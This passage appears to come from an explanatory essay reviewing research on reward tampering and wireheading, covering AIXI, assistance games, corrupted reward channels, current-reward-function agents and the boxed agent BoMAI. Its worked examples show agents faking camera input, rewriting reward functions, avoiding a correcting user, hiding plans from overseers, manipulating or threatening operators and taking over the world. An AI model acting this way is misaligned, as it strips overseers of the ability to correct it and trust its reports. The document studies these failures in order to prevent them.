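Here β measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. In a test site without lava, a goal that forbids lava and one that ignores it give every route the same score, so the reward function Alice writes is no evidence for either. The robot remains unsure about lava and, because it plans cautiously, drives around it. In grid-world tests it did so even when it had no ready-made way to recognise lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a listener who hears that some of the apples are red and concludes that not all of them are.

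AIXI faces a similar tie between the intended hypothesis and the signal hypothesis, because honest rewards fit both. Alice's robot responds to its tie with caution, but its designers have correctly told it what the written function was and where Alice tested it, and it cannot tamper with either.

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* proves that the best possible assistant must sometimes interfere with what the human observes, even when the two share a goal. An assistant might, for example, hide the prices of two holidays to find out which one its user would enjoy more. The user might not mind, but would find it hard to tell this apart from deception with a worse motive.

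Assistance games are also hard to use. *AssistanceZero* notes that researchers have solved only very simple ones and gives two reasons. The machine has to plan while unsure of the goal, which is computationally intractable in general, and it needs a model of how people respond to what it does. If that model is wrong, the machine may learn the wrong goal from good evidence. *AssistanceZero* still proposes assistance games as a replacement for the usual training of chatbots on human ratings.

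### When the message is corrupted

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017), asked what an agent can learn from rewards that may be wrong. In their model, every state of the world has a true reward, which reflects what the designers want, and an observed reward, which the agent receives. A corruption function C turns one into the other:

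observed reward in state s = C(s, true reward in state s)

In most states, C leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C turns every true reward there into 1. The model also covers reward hacking without tampering. A program trained to race boats learned to circle a lagoon and hit the same targets repeatedly. Its observed reward was high, but its true reward was 0 because it lost every race.

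Everitt and colleagues measure failure by regret, the amount of true reward an agent loses compared with one that knew from the start which world it was in. Their no-free-lunch theorem shows that if any true reward function might be combined with any corruption function, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible policy. The robot can't be sure of doing better by leaving the shower to bake cakes, because the rewards for baking might be the corrupt ones.

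They then made the problem easier by adding assumptions. The designers can guarantee that some states, such as being back in the lab, are not corrupt, and at most q of the remaining states are corrupt. The agent can reach every state and stay in any of them, and many states have a high true reward. They compared two agents under these assumptions. One maximises observed reward, as AIXI does. The other uses observed reward only as evidence and maximises expected true reward, which is roughly what the commenter asks for.

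Both agents can fail almost completely. Everitt and colleagues proved that some sets of environments meet all these assumptions and still give both agents a worst-case long-run regret of 1 − 1/N per step, where N is the number of states. With 25 states, that is 0.96 out of a possible 1. The second agent aims for high true reward but can't find out which observed rewards are corrupt. After visiting every state, it settles on whichever observed reward seems the best sign of a high true reward, and the state that shows it may be corrupt.

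An agent can care only about what the message means and still end up in the shower, which is a serious problem for the idea that AIXI goes wrong only because it ignores the message.

### Feedback about somewhere else

The robot has trouble learning the shower's true reward because it gets feedback about the shower only while standing in it. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets an agent in one state learn the reward of another state. The robot could then ask somebody in the kitchen whether standing in the shower is good.

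The smallest example has two states, each worth 0 or 1, and the agent knows that at most one is corrupt. In both states, it is told that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1. Both states would have to be corrupt for this to be false, so it must be true. An ordinary agent would only see a 0 in state 1 and a 1 in state 2. It couldn't rule out that both states are worth 0 and state 2 is corrupt, or that both are worth 1 and state 1 is corrupt.

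"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" proves that an agent that uses reward as evidence will have average regret that approaches zero over time, if it can observe each state's reward either from a safe state or from more than 2q states. Here q is the maximum number of corrupt states. If two states may be corrupt, five observing states are enough, because at least three of them give the true reward and form a majority.

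| Source of feedback | What the agent can learn about | Can it check every state? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | The state it is in | Only if nothing is corrupt |
| Watching a person act | States a few steps away | Often not |
| Stories | Anything a story can describe | Plausibly |
| Careful human evaluations | Any state, from inside the lab | Plausibly |

Watching people is not enough because an action mostly reveals how the person compares the states within reach. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which the machine, while in state 2, always observes the person trying to stay there, and half of the attempts fail. She may like state 2, or she may keep trying to leave and succeed half the time, while the machine's sensors record her attempts to leave as attempts to stay. Both explanations predict the same observations, and nothing she does in state 1 helps to distinguish them.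 A machine that assigns a low probability to faulty sensors will stay in state 2 forever, even if she wants to leave.

The theorem works because the sources can fail separately. Everitt and colleagues consider sensor faults that depend on where the agent is, and say that biased evaluators and irrational people require other assumptions. If five people's reports all pass through one computer, they amount to one source, because anyone who controls the computer controls all five reports. The agent in the theorem can also always return to its other sources. The theorem therefore doesn't cover an agent that could permanently seize the computer, which is the most important case for an agent as capable as AIXI.

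Where cross-checking is impossible, Everitt and colleagues suggest a less thorough agent, called a quantilising agent, which picks a state at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold and stays there. They tested it on a grid of 25 tiles, where several goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9 and one corrupt tile showed a reward of 1 but had a true reward of 0. A standard learning agent averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and a true reward of 0.01. A quantilising agent with a threshold of 0.8 had about the same observed reward but a true reward of 0.77, though its results varied a lot between runs. The method depends on good states far outnumbering corrupt ones.

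### Learning a goal without choosing the evidence

A year earlier, *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) tried to remove the agent's incentive to corrupt its evidence. The agent tries to maximize an unknown utility function, which assigns a number to each state of the world, and it uses rewards to infer that function.

Treating reward as evidence about the correct utility function does not by itself remove the incentive to tamper with it. Suppose a chess-playing agent gives a 2/3 probability to a utility function on which losing is worth −1 and a 1/3 probability to one on which losing is worth 1. Both functions assign 0 to an undecided position. The agent can lose on purpose and rig its sensor to report a reward of 1. Only the second function fits a reward of 1 after a loss, so the agent becomes certain of that function and now values losing at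 1. Everitt and Hutter proved that such an agent values every action exactly as an ordinary reward-maximiser does, so it has the same incentive to tamper with its reward, even though it uses the reward only as evidence for its goal.

To prevent this, they compare two of the agent's beliefs. B(r | s) is the probability that the agent expects to receive reward r in state s, allowing for anything it may have done to its sensors. C(r | s) is the probability that state s deserves reward r, given what the agent believes about its goal. The agent may take an action only if

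B(r | s) = C(r | s)

for every reward r and every state s that the action might lead to. With the rigged sensor, the agent is certain to receive 1, so B is 1. But it thought there was only a 1/3 chance that a loss deserves 1, so C is 1/3 and the constraint forbids the action.

| Action | Value without the constraint | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the position undecided | 0 | Yes |
| Lose, with an honest sensor | −1/3 | Yes |
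| Lose, with the sensor rigged to show 1 | 1 | No |

The agent can still learn under this constraint. Everitt and Hutter illustrate this with the example of opening a fridge. Deciding to look inside shouldn't change how likely you think it is that there is milk, but seeing the milk should. Holding a picture of milk in front of your eyes as you open the door breaks the constraint, because you know in advance what you will conclude. They proved that under the constraint, the value of an action depends only on the states it leads to and on the agent's current beliefs about its goal. It doesn't depend on the reward, so the agent gains nothing by faking it.

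A seemingly simpler agent would pursue its current best guess about the goal and update that guess as rewards come in. Everitt and Hutter warn that this agent would try to avoid learning, because a later version of itself with a different guess would work against the goal it pursues now.

They tested their design on a toy problem with ten possible utility functions and 20 states, combining five situations with four sensor conditions: honest, inverted, stuck at −3 or stuck at 3. A reward-maximiser always chose a state with the sensor stuck at 3. The constrained agent worked out the required beliefs about its goal from two states that the designers knew to be honest, and under most settings the constraint let it choose only states with an honest sensor.

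The agent in both the proof and the experiment takes one action and receives one reward, so neither covers an agent that gains control of the reward channel through many small steps. The designers also have to supply beliefs B and C that agree whenever the sensor is accurate. Everitt and Hutter show how to do this when there are finitely many utility functions and some states where the sensor is known to be accurate. They leave open how to do it for a hypothesis class as broad as AIXI's, and whether the agent would accept correction. An agent with no reason to tamper might still corrupt its sensor by accident. In the chess example, the constraint permits a sensor stuck at 0.

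*Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online* later distinguished two properties that a safe learning process might have. A process is unriggable if the agent can't push it towards a goal that is easier to achieve. It is uninfluenceable if it works only by learning facts about the environment, such as what a person already wanted. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, and the converse holds when the set of possible environments is large enough. The distinction matters for human feedback because an agent can make people easier to please, as well as get them to misreport what pleases them.

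### How three learning agents treated their feedback

Most simulations send reward to the agent through a channel it cannot touch. *REALab* (Kumar, Uesato et al., 2020) describes a simulated world that instead stores feedback as the distance between two blocks on the floor, so an agent that moves a block changes its own feedback. The corruption is temporary if the agent moves one block and permanent if it moves the other.

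The agents' task was to collect apples. Small apples were worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door was worth 10. The three agents differed in the feedback they learned from.

| Feedback | What the agent did with it | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the last step | Maximised it | Went straight to the blocks, carried them off and ignored the apples |
| A demonstrator's action | Copied it | Collected apples and left the blocks alone |
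| A score for each possible action | Chose the action with the highest score | Collected apples, but picked up a block whenever it came close to one |

The scores were much richer than the rewards, since they measured how good each action was for the rest of the task. The agent still tampered, because it chose actions to make the number in the blocks as high as possible. It tampered less than the reward agent only because it considered one step at a time and never planned a route to the blocks. The imitator treated its feedback as an example to copy, so it gained nothing from a bigger number. Kumar and colleagues point out that it could in theory have fixed the blocks in place to make the demonstrator easier to imitate, but they saw no sign of this.

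The experiment used small agents in a simple game, with trained neural networks in place of human supervisors. Still, it shows that more detailed feedback is not enough to prevent tampering. It also matters whether the agent is trying to get particular feedback.

### Whether the ambiguity comes back

Inverse reinforcement learning is among the proposed remedies that worry Cohen and colleagues. As the commenter recounts their argument, a machine in an assistance game also observes the human through hardware, so the same ambiguity arises. If a camera records a person's gestures, the goal might be whatever her actual gestures express or whatever the recorded gestures express, and these differ once somebody edits the recording.

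The commenter finds it odd that Cohen and colleagues give their learner unlimited ability but let the human send only the crudest signals. The commenter also objects that they rank the machine's hypotheses by a rough analogy with AIXI, which doesn't solve assistance games. Finally, the commenter argues that people also know everything reaches them through their senses, yet they learn what other people want.

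When AIXI holds a card in front of the camera, it learns from the reward that follows that the trick works. A machine in an assistance game receives no such reward, so even if it assigns the recording hypothesis a 10% probability, it has no way to confirm that hypothesis. Suppose honest work achieves 0.8 of the maximum under either hypothesis, and faking the recording would raise this to 1 if the recording is what counts. The expected gain from faking is 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02. If the recording is not what counts, faking leaves the person worse off by L, because the machine no longer sees what she wants, so the expected loss is 0.9 × L. Faking has a positive expected value only if L is below about 0.022.

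A machine that still has a lot to learn from her would therefore leave the recording alone, but one that already knows her well would lose little by faking it, and even less if it kept a private copy of the genuine recording. This makes the hardware argument weaker against an assistance-game learner than against AIXI, but doesn't refute it.

The usual definition of an assistance game gives the recording hypothesis no weight, because it makes the human a separate player whose actions the machine simply sees. In *The hard core of alignment (is robustifying RL)*, from May 2026, Wyeth objects to this assumption. Designers might define the human as whoever is using a certain computer terminal, but it is unclear what goals a terminal would have, and Wyeth points out that the machine could seize it and become its own boss. Recognising a person from sensory data is easy enough until the machine can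 alter the data. Wyeth calls cooperative inverse reinforcement learning a superficial patch, because it assumes either a perfectly rational human or an exact description of every way she departs from rationality.

The designers could let the machine learn which part of the world is the human, as they would let it learn to recognise cats. Wyeth worries that the machine might become able to interfere with its own training before it has learned to care what the human wants, because learning what a person wants in many different situations requires it to act, explore and become competent. Wyeth also asks whether any feedback, however rich, differs in kind from a more detailed reward, and leaves the question open.

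The comparison with people does show that seeing the world through hardware doesn't by itself stop a learner from finding out what others want and caring about it. Wyeth agrees that humans somehow grow up to be nice, and not by deferring to others all their lives. But few children get the chance to change what their parents appear to say, and nobody knows how to write down the dispositions that children start with. Wyeth also doubts that evolution selected very strongly for caring about other people's preferences, so such caring may be hard to turn into a training objective.

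The commenter is right that the case against AIXI doesn't automatically apply to a machine built to solve an assistance game. By the commenter's account, Cohen and colleagues connect the two only by analogy. But the commenter has not shown how to make a machine treat the right person as the human in the game once it can control what it sees of her. The commenter also describes evidence worth having, which would be a series of agents, each better at assistance games than the last, ending with one that becomes as insensitive to people's signals as AIXI.

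## What access to the agent's workings would change

Designers who could inspect the agent's internals might not have to teach it whom to serve. They could look in its model of the world for that person and write a goal that refers to her. The remedies researchers can propose depend on which of Wyeth's access levels they assume.

| What designers can read or set | What they could do | Research that assumes it |
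|---|---|---|
| Behaviour only | Set incentives from outside | Debate, assistance games |
| Predicted probabilities | Ask what the agent expects to follow from a plan | Work on AIXI and its variants |
| The planning step and the goal | Replace reward with another goal, or change how far ahead the agent looks | Work on AIXI variants and on current-reward-function optimisation |
| Concepts in the world model | Define the goal by a concept, such as a clean floor | Natural latents |
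| Fine-grained learning dynamics | Choose training data so that the right behaviour develops | Singular learning theory |

In a debate, two strong agents argue before a weaker judge. Proponents look for rules that would lead the judge to the truth if both agents argued as well as they could, an approach that requires no access to the agents' workings. Researchers studying natural latents start with almost no access and try to gain more by working out which concepts a model uses. Singular learning theory is a mathematical account of how a network's structure forms during training, and the safety researchers who use it hope to steer what the network learns, mostly by choosing its data. Wyeth worries that they focus too closely on the details of learning. Knowing how a network learns doesn't tell them which behaviours they should want from it, and they may get only one attempt if a badly trained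 agent resists correction.

Researchers who work on AIXI usually picture a predictive model whose workings nobody can read, but with visible probabilities and a separate planning step on top. Wyeth thinks this is about the right level of access to assume for present-day AI, but that it may still be optimistic. A network trained only to predict text exposes its probabilities, but reinforcement learning then turns it into a policy with no planning step that anyone can inspect.

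### What Rice's theorem rules out

Suppose a household robot runs AIXI, and its designers can see every program in its mixture and each program's weight. They want to sort the programs by whether covering the camera ever brings reward.

No tool can correctly sort every environment by whether covering the camera can bring reward. For any program X, we can write an environment that runs X in the background, one step for each step of the agent. This environment rewards only a clean floor while X is running, and also rewards a covered camera once X has finished. Covering the camera can bring reward only if X eventually finishes, so a tool that always sorted correctly would reveal whether X finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can determine this for every X. Rice's theorem extends the argument to every property of what programs do, except those that all programs share or all lack.

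The theorem applies to tools that must work on every program. Designers could still understand many individual programs, and a tool could answer "unknown" for the rest. But AIXI's mixture contains a program for every computable environment, nobody wrote those programs to be readable, and the ones marked "unknown" might have most of the mixture's weight.

Even if designers understood each program, they might not learn what AIXI believes about the floor. Two programs can give the same probability to every percept after every sequence of actions, even if one simulates a kitchen and the other uses equations in which nothing corresponds to a floor. Because their predictions are identical, no evidence can change their relative weights, and no general procedure can check whether two programs are equivalent in this way. AIXI's choices depend only on the combined predictions, so its behaviour is the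 same whichever program we call its belief. Wyeth therefore treats the mixture's probabilities, and the plans built on them, as the natural things to read.

Designers could use those probabilities to calculate the reward AIXI expects from a sequence of motor commands that covers the camera. If it expects 0.95 per step from covering the camera and 0.8 from honest work, they know it will cover the camera. But they have to recognise the plan as tampering, and AIXI's forecast of its camera images may not help, because a successful forgery would show a clean floor.

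Reading the agent's plans can also deter it from tampering. In the earlier example of secret preparation, AIXI tampers if its chance of success is above 80%. Designers who read its plans and foiled one attempt in five would cut a 95% chance to 76%, making honest work the better choice. AIXI would have to learn this from how people treat its actions, since none of its hypotheses allows the environment to respond to its thoughts. Its goal would still be to maximize reward, and it would now have a reason to stop people from reading its plans, because that would restore its 95% chance.

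### Judging the future by today's reward function

Everitt and Hutter (2018), in *The Alignment Problem for Bayesian History-Based Reinforcement Learners*, identify one key advantage people have over a more intelligent machine: they decide its goals and how it pursues them. Everitt and Hutter give two reasons why this advantage is hard to use. The first is that human values are specific, so a goal that omits one of them may lead to a repellent outcome, such as a universe that repeats a single happy experience until the end of time. The second is Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

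One definition of misalignment is the expected difference between the agent's utility and the designers', over the histories that the agent's own behaviour produces. This definition helps explain why a bad goal can look harmless for a long time. Two goals that assign the same utility to honest work but different utilities to forged camera images may differ very little by this measure until the agent starts forging images.

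*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2021) examines how changing an agent's goal could remove its incentive to tamper with its reward. The paper distinguishes the implemented reward function, a program that turns information about the world into a number, from the information that program receives. An agent can tamper by rewriting the program or by feeding it false inputs.

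Their running example is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. In the version with a reward function that can change, the reward at each step is

a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area)

The user wants diamonds and no rocks, so a should be 1 and b should be −1. By mistake, the agent starts with these values swapped. Walking over the user's tile corrects both. The grid also has a tile for each number, and stepping on one flips the sign of that number.

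Suppose there are two rocks and one diamond. The mistaken function gives at most 2 per step, for two rocks and no diamond, and the corrected function gives at most 1, for the diamond alone. An ordinary reward-maximiser therefore tampers by setting both numbers to 1, because it can then collect all three objects and receive 3, although the result is worth −1 by the user's standard.

Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a remedy in 2007 for a hypothetical agent that could rewrite its own code. At every step, the agent imagines possible futures and scores them with the reward function it has now:

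ordinary agent: maximise the sum of R(state at t; reward function at t)

current-reward-function agent: maximise the sum of R(state at t; reward function now)

Under current-RF optimisation, as Everitt and colleagues call it, the agent scores possible futures with its current reward function, so changing that function no longer makes a future look better. An agent that now wants rocks gains nothing by changing the function so that diamonds count too.

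The agent may still care which reward function its later self will use. Under the current, mistaken function, two rocks are worth 2 per step. If the agent walks over the user's tile, its later self will throw out the rocks and bring in the diamond, which the current function scores at −1. An agent that takes this into account goes around the user and collects rocks, so it resists correction even though it doesn't tamper to inflate its reward.

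An alternative agent plans as though its current reward function will never change. It expects to collect rocks whether or not it crosses the user's tile, so it rates both routes equally and has no reason to avoid her. Once she corrects its reward function to favor diamonds, it collects those instead. Everitt and colleagues don't favor either design in every case. An agent that plans for changes will protect its reward function from accidents, while one that ignores them will let people change it.

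| Agent | What it does in the grid |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward-maximiser | Makes both numbers 1 and collects everything |
| Current-RF agent that plans for changes to its reward function | Avoids the user and the number tiles, and collects rocks |
| Current-RF agent that ignores such changes | Lets the user correct it and collects diamonds |
| Agent that treats the user's correction as evidence about her goal | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
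| Agent that predicts what the user would have set | Works out that she would reward diamonds, and collects them |

The evidence-based agent in the table belongs to the same family as the learner in an assistance game. Its designers have to specify how a user's corrections depend on what she wants, because the agent never observes her goal and so can't learn this from data. The predicting agent avoids that problem by predicting what reward function the user would have chosen if the agent had followed some fixed, harmless policy, such as walking up to her and staying there. It can learn this from experience as long as she would respond by the same rules in the real and imagined cases, but it may ignore a real correction that she would not have made in the imagined one. Both agents also have an incentive to learn more about the goal, and Everitt and colleagues note that this could lead an agent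 to interrogate the user by force.

Of the five, the current-RF agent that ignores changes comes closest to the openness to correction that cooperation requires. But because it is indifferent to changes, it has no more reason to keep the correction channel working than to break it. It might drive over the cable that carries the user's updates if the cable lay on the shortest route.

The result also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other people could read the function, the agent might want to change it to convince them that it would cooperate. The function must also score states of the world, not its own future settings. For the agent that plans for changes, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Otherwise the agent might alter it just to see how the user reacts.

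Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, tested the idea in a grid where words on the floor set the rules and the agent can push the words around. An ordinary learning agent soon learned to push the reward word so that it got reward for rocks, which were more plentiful than diamonds. The current-RF agent did not push the word. The ordinary agent received more reward, but the current-RF agent was much better at collecting diamonds.

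For this to work, the agent needs what Everitt and colleagues call query access to the reward function, which means it can find out how the function would score an outcome that has not happened. AIXI lacks this access because it only receives a number after each action. The experiment also gave the agent its concepts in advance. The program kept one estimate for rocks in the goal area and another for diamonds, and the current rule determined which one it maximised. Wyeth's broader worry about this style of research applies here. The causal diagrams it uses make it natural to assume that the agent represents the world as the diagram does, which may give designers an illusion of control over an agent that has learned its own representation.

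### When the inputs are false

Everitt and colleagues change the grid so that the agent sees only four nearby tiles, and the reward function counts the diamonds in the agent's latest view of the goal area. One tile adds a fake diamond to the view, like a small picture taped to a camera lens, and the fake stays there as the agent moves. The agent gets the most reward by adding four fake diamonds and then walking to the goal area.

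Current-RF optimisation does not stop the agent from tampering with the camera that feeds its reward function. Such tampering leaves the reward function unchanged, and the current function gives full reward to a future in which the camera shows four diamonds. Similarly, a self-driving car has an incentive to stop driving if its faulty GPS can be made to report that it has arrived. An agent that relies on the same camera as the reward function may hesitate to cover the lens, because it needs to see. If the reward function has a separate camera, the agent no longer has that reason to leave the lens uncovered.

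A reward function that scores the whole history of actions and observations could in principle prevent the forgery. In this grid, it could reward the agent only for moving one step up, then one step right, and then stopping, which brings in the real diamond. Everitt and colleagues show that such a function always exists if some fixed rule for choosing actions reliably completes the task. But designers who could write that function could program the actions directly, so in practice they need a function that rewards success without prescribing how to achieve it.

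Bill Hibbard suggested in 2012 that the agent's goal should refer to its model of the world. Suppose a robot estimates a 10% chance that the kitchen floor is clean. It expects vacuuming to raise this to 95%. Holding a photograph of a clean floor in front of its camera would leave the estimate at 10%, because its model would include the photograph as the source of the image. If the robot's reward depends on the camera image, it expects 0.95 from vacuuming and 1 from the photograph, so it uses the photograph. If its utility depends on the modelled floor instead, the expected value of the photograph falls to 0.10 and the robot vacuums.

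Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, compares an agent that has a model-based utility function to himself deciding not to take methamphetamine. Using his model of the world, he predicts that he would become an addict who no longer valued his health or his wife, and he judges that future by what he values now. The agent would likewise judge a delusion box by what it expects to happen outside the box.

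Judging the future this way also answers Majha and colleagues' worry that a robot rewarded for its beliefs might edit its memory. If the robot scores every plan with its current model, it predicts that the floor will stay dirty after the edit. It would gain from the edit only if it scored plans with the edited model. Everitt and colleagues reach the same conclusion for an agent that ignores future changes to its predictive model. An agent that plans for such changes may instead have an incentive to prevent them, and so may resist further training.

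Hibbard concedes that this approach needs an accurate model, but he thinks inaccurate models cause simpler disasters than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. This reply covers errors that would ruin any plan, but not a model that predicts well and leaves out something the designers care about. Training a model to predict observations only rewards representing things that might show up in a later observation. If a robot can never look under the fridge, and the dirt there affects nothing it can see, the model can predict perfectly without representing that dirt.

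Designers also have to interpret the model correctly. Suppose it stores a 90% belief that the floor is clean as the pair (0.9, 0.1), and the utility function reads the first number as the chance of a clean floor. After more training, the model might store the same belief as (0.1, 0.9), and the old utility function would then reward the agent for believing the floor is dirty. Even if the encoding never changed, an agent could look for unusual belief states that the function misreads, which would be reward hacking inside its own model.

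### AIXI with any goal

Each of AIXI's hypotheses is a separate program. One may represent a kitchen as moving particles while another uses a coarse map, so there is no single store of beliefs where designers could find AIXI's representation of the kitchen floor. To give AIXI a goal other than reward, they have to state the goal in terms of something all these programs share, most obviously the history of actions and percepts.

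In *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI in this way. They replace the discounted sum of rewards with a utility function u, which assigns a number to each possible history:

value of a policy = expected value of u(history)

Ordinary AIXI is the special case in which u adds up discounted rewards. For other choices of u, the percepts need not contain rewards. One motive for the extension is safety. Wyeth and Hutter cite the argument that AIXI would seek power whatever rewards people gave it, and they suggest that designers may want to specify the goal separately from the rest of the agent.

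Some goals leave the agent with no best policy. Suppose it may press a button once, and pressing at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. Waiting one more step is always better, but never pressing is worth 0. Wyeth and Hutter exclude such cases by requiring the utility function u to be continuous, which means that two histories must have nearly equal utility if they agree for long enough. The button breaks this rule because pressing at step one million and never pressing are the same for 999,999 steps, but their utilities differ by almost 1. They prove that a best policy always exists when u is continuous.

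The continuity condition excludes some goals that people might want. For example, "the floor eventually becomes clean and stays clean forever" is not continuous, because no finite history settles whether it will come true. Designers could avoid this problem by discounting, so that each further day of cleanliness adds a little less value.

They would also have to decide how to value an unfinished history. Some programs in AIXI's mixture stop producing percepts, and no procedure can remove them all. Many researchers treat the probability that percepts stop as a chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter think it is equally natural to treat it as ignorance, because the hypothesis doesn't specify what comes next. In that case the agent could plan for the worst continuation.

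Two actions illustrate the first reading. One always gives a reward of 1. The other gives 2, but each time there is a 50% chance that the interaction ends before the reward arrives. The reward at step t has a weight of 2^(−t). Under the ignorance reading, the worst that can follow is a reward of 1 per step, the lowest in this environment.

| What the agent assumes when percepts stop | Value of the safe action | Value of the risky action |
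|---|---|---|
| It is dead and gets nothing more | 1 | 0.67 |
| The worst possible rewards follow | 1 | 1.33 |

The agent takes the safe action in one case and the risky one in the other, even though the rewards and probabilities are the same. If rewards of 0 were possible, the two readings would agree. By choosing the utility function, designers therefore also influence how the agent treats its own death. However, Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that a break in a hypothesis's predictions usually corresponds to a real chance of death.

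The mathematics does not determine u, and a simple choice can bring back the old incentive. If u counts the steps at which the camera shows a clean floor, the photograph is still the best plan. *Response to: Universal agents and utility functions*, a 2012 post by Alex Mennen, makes this objection to Heinisch's earlier proposal for a similar agent. Since u can also depend on actions, designers could make it penalise those that look like tampering. Mennen points out that the penalty would have to be perfect, because the agent would exploit any flaw in it.

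Mennen proposed defining utility over the programs themselves. The agent would consider each program q that could have produced its history so far, and would choose its actions to maximise

sum over programs q of 2^(−length of q) × U(q, actions)

Here U computes everything that happens in the world of program q when the agent takes those actions, and scores the result. In a world where the floor is dirty behind a photograph, the score could reflect the dirt. Mennen concluded that such an agent would be in no danger of wireheading.

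In the comments, Heinisch replied that this solves the problem only if the designers can specify which environments contain delusion boxes. One answer was that AIXI should handle this easily, since it considers both the program in which the floor is clean and the one in which a picture hides the dirt. AIXI can work out how likely each program is, but the designers still have to write a U that recognises a clean floor in any program. By Rice's theorem, no U that always finishes its calculation can get this right for every program.

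Heinisch also observed that Mennen's proposal is a special case of utility over histories. A history's utility is the average score of the programs that would have produced it, weighted as AIXI weights them. Suppose the robot has held up a photograph and its camera shows a clean floor. If programs in which the floor is dirty have 90% of the weight and score 0, and those in which it is clean have 10% and score 1, the history's utility is 0.10, the same figure that Hibbard's approach gave for the photograph. A utility function over percept histories can therefore resist false inputs, but only if somebody has already built into it a judgement about what causes the percepts.

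A further difficulty is that different programs can produce the same percepts. One might simulate the people in the agent's world in full, while another simulates no one. If U depends on what happens to people, it would score the two programs differently, but no observation would let the agent determine which is true. The agent would always have to rely on the programs' starting weights, which depend on the programming language.

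### Finding the goal among the agent's concepts

Reading an AIXI agent's internal workings does not change its preference for reward, but giving it a different goal can remove its incentive to tamper. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, an agent has no incentive to tamper with its reward function or its inputs if it combines a belief-based goal with indifference to changes in that goal. They say this leaves open how to specify a good reward function. For example, a robot whose goal refers to visible dirt will still sweep dirt under the rug, even if it reads its own beliefs accurately.

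If designers can read an agent's model, they can do part of that task by searching it. Suppose they find two features in a robot's beliefs, one that tracks whether the floor is clean and one that tracks whether the camera will show a clean floor. If they test the robot only with the camera uncovered, the two features will always agree, much as the intended and signal hypotheses agree about honest rewards.

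Here, however, the designers can tell the features apart by letting the robot watch them put a photograph in front of its camera while the floor is dirty. They can then define the goal using the feature that still registers the dirt. Cohen's objection to holding up a sheet of paper during training doesn't apply, because designers who set the goal directly don't need to send the agent a message about it.

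The designers' test can distinguish two features only if they differ in a situation the designers can stage and judge. One feature might mean "the floor is clean" and another "anyone who inspects the floor will think it is clean". Since the designers check the floor by inspecting it, their verdicts will always match the second feature, and will also match the first unless an inspection goes wrong. If they pick the second, the robot will gain by fooling the inspectors, even though it will have no incentive to tamper with its camera or its reward.

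## Short horizons, pessimism and human mentors

Designers who cannot find the concept of a clean floor in an agent's world model could let the agent keep maximising reward but change when or how it acts. They could limit how far ahead it plans, make it cautious about anything unfamiliar, or have a person act in its place at certain moments. These designs require less access to the agent than choosing a goal from its world model does, because the designers need to read at most the reward it expects.

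### An agent that plans for one episode

*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* introduces the agent in the sealed room, whose prior penalises memory, and calls it BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. BoMAI works in episodes with a fixed number of steps and tries to maximise only the current episode's reward. At each step it displays a short text on a screen, and a human operator types back a text and a reward. The operator can leave only by pressing a button that ends the episode, and BoMAI then receives a reward of 0 for every remaining step.

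Suppose an episode lasts 100 steps and honest work brings a reward of 0.8 per step. If BoMAI persuades the operator to leave after 60 steps and seize a power station on its behalf, it loses the reward from the remaining 40 steps, which is 32 of the 80 it could have earned. Nothing the operator does outside can make up for this, because the episode's rewards are already fixed, so BoMAI would have no reason to take over the world even if it knew exactly how.

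BoMAI needs the room as well as a short horizon. The agent with a discount factor of 0.9 did its task only because tampering took ten steps, and it would have tampered if a quicker method had been available. BoMAI cannot use the outside world to tamper with its reward during an episode, because the episode always ends before its influence can leave the room. AIXI has no such limit, and Cohen and colleagues expect it to take over the world if that would give it control of its reward.

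BoMAI can still gain reward by flattering or misleading the operator into typing 1. *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* acknowledges this and argues that people can safely correct such failures by trial and error. If a convincing answer turns out to be wrong, the operators could become better judges by asking BoMAI, in a later episode, for the best argument against its next proposal. This works as long as nobody relies on a wrong answer in the outside world before discovering the mistake.

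BoMAI could also threaten to cause damage outside unless it gets a high reward. It would have no reason to call off the threat afterwards, since it doesn't care what happens outside. According to the paper, BoMAI can act outside only through the operator, who could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. But the paper also acknowledges that an operator might serve BoMAI without knowing it, and that operator would not know what to avoid doing.

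To learn without dangerous experiments, BoMAI leaves exploration to a human mentor, who is not the operator. Before each episode, it estimates how much it would learn if the mentor chose all the actions. The more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand the episode to the mentor. Since it starts with a finite amount of uncertainty, it can learn only a finite amount, and the chance that it calls the mentor shrinks towards zero. The paper proves that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward per episode as the mentor would.

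The safety proof also covers only the long run, after BoMAI has learned that outside events cannot affect its current rewards. An informal argument for the early period is that BoMAI should learn that opening the door stops its reward long before it has learned enough about the unseen outside world to make elaborate plans there. The largest drawback is that BoMAI can't do any job that requires it to act outside the room or to optimize for results that arrive after the episode.

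### Planning for the worst case

An agent that acts in the outside world for years needs another reason to leave its reward channel alone. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed a pessimistic agent. It ranks its hypotheses by probability and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the policy with the highest worst-case value across these hypotheses.

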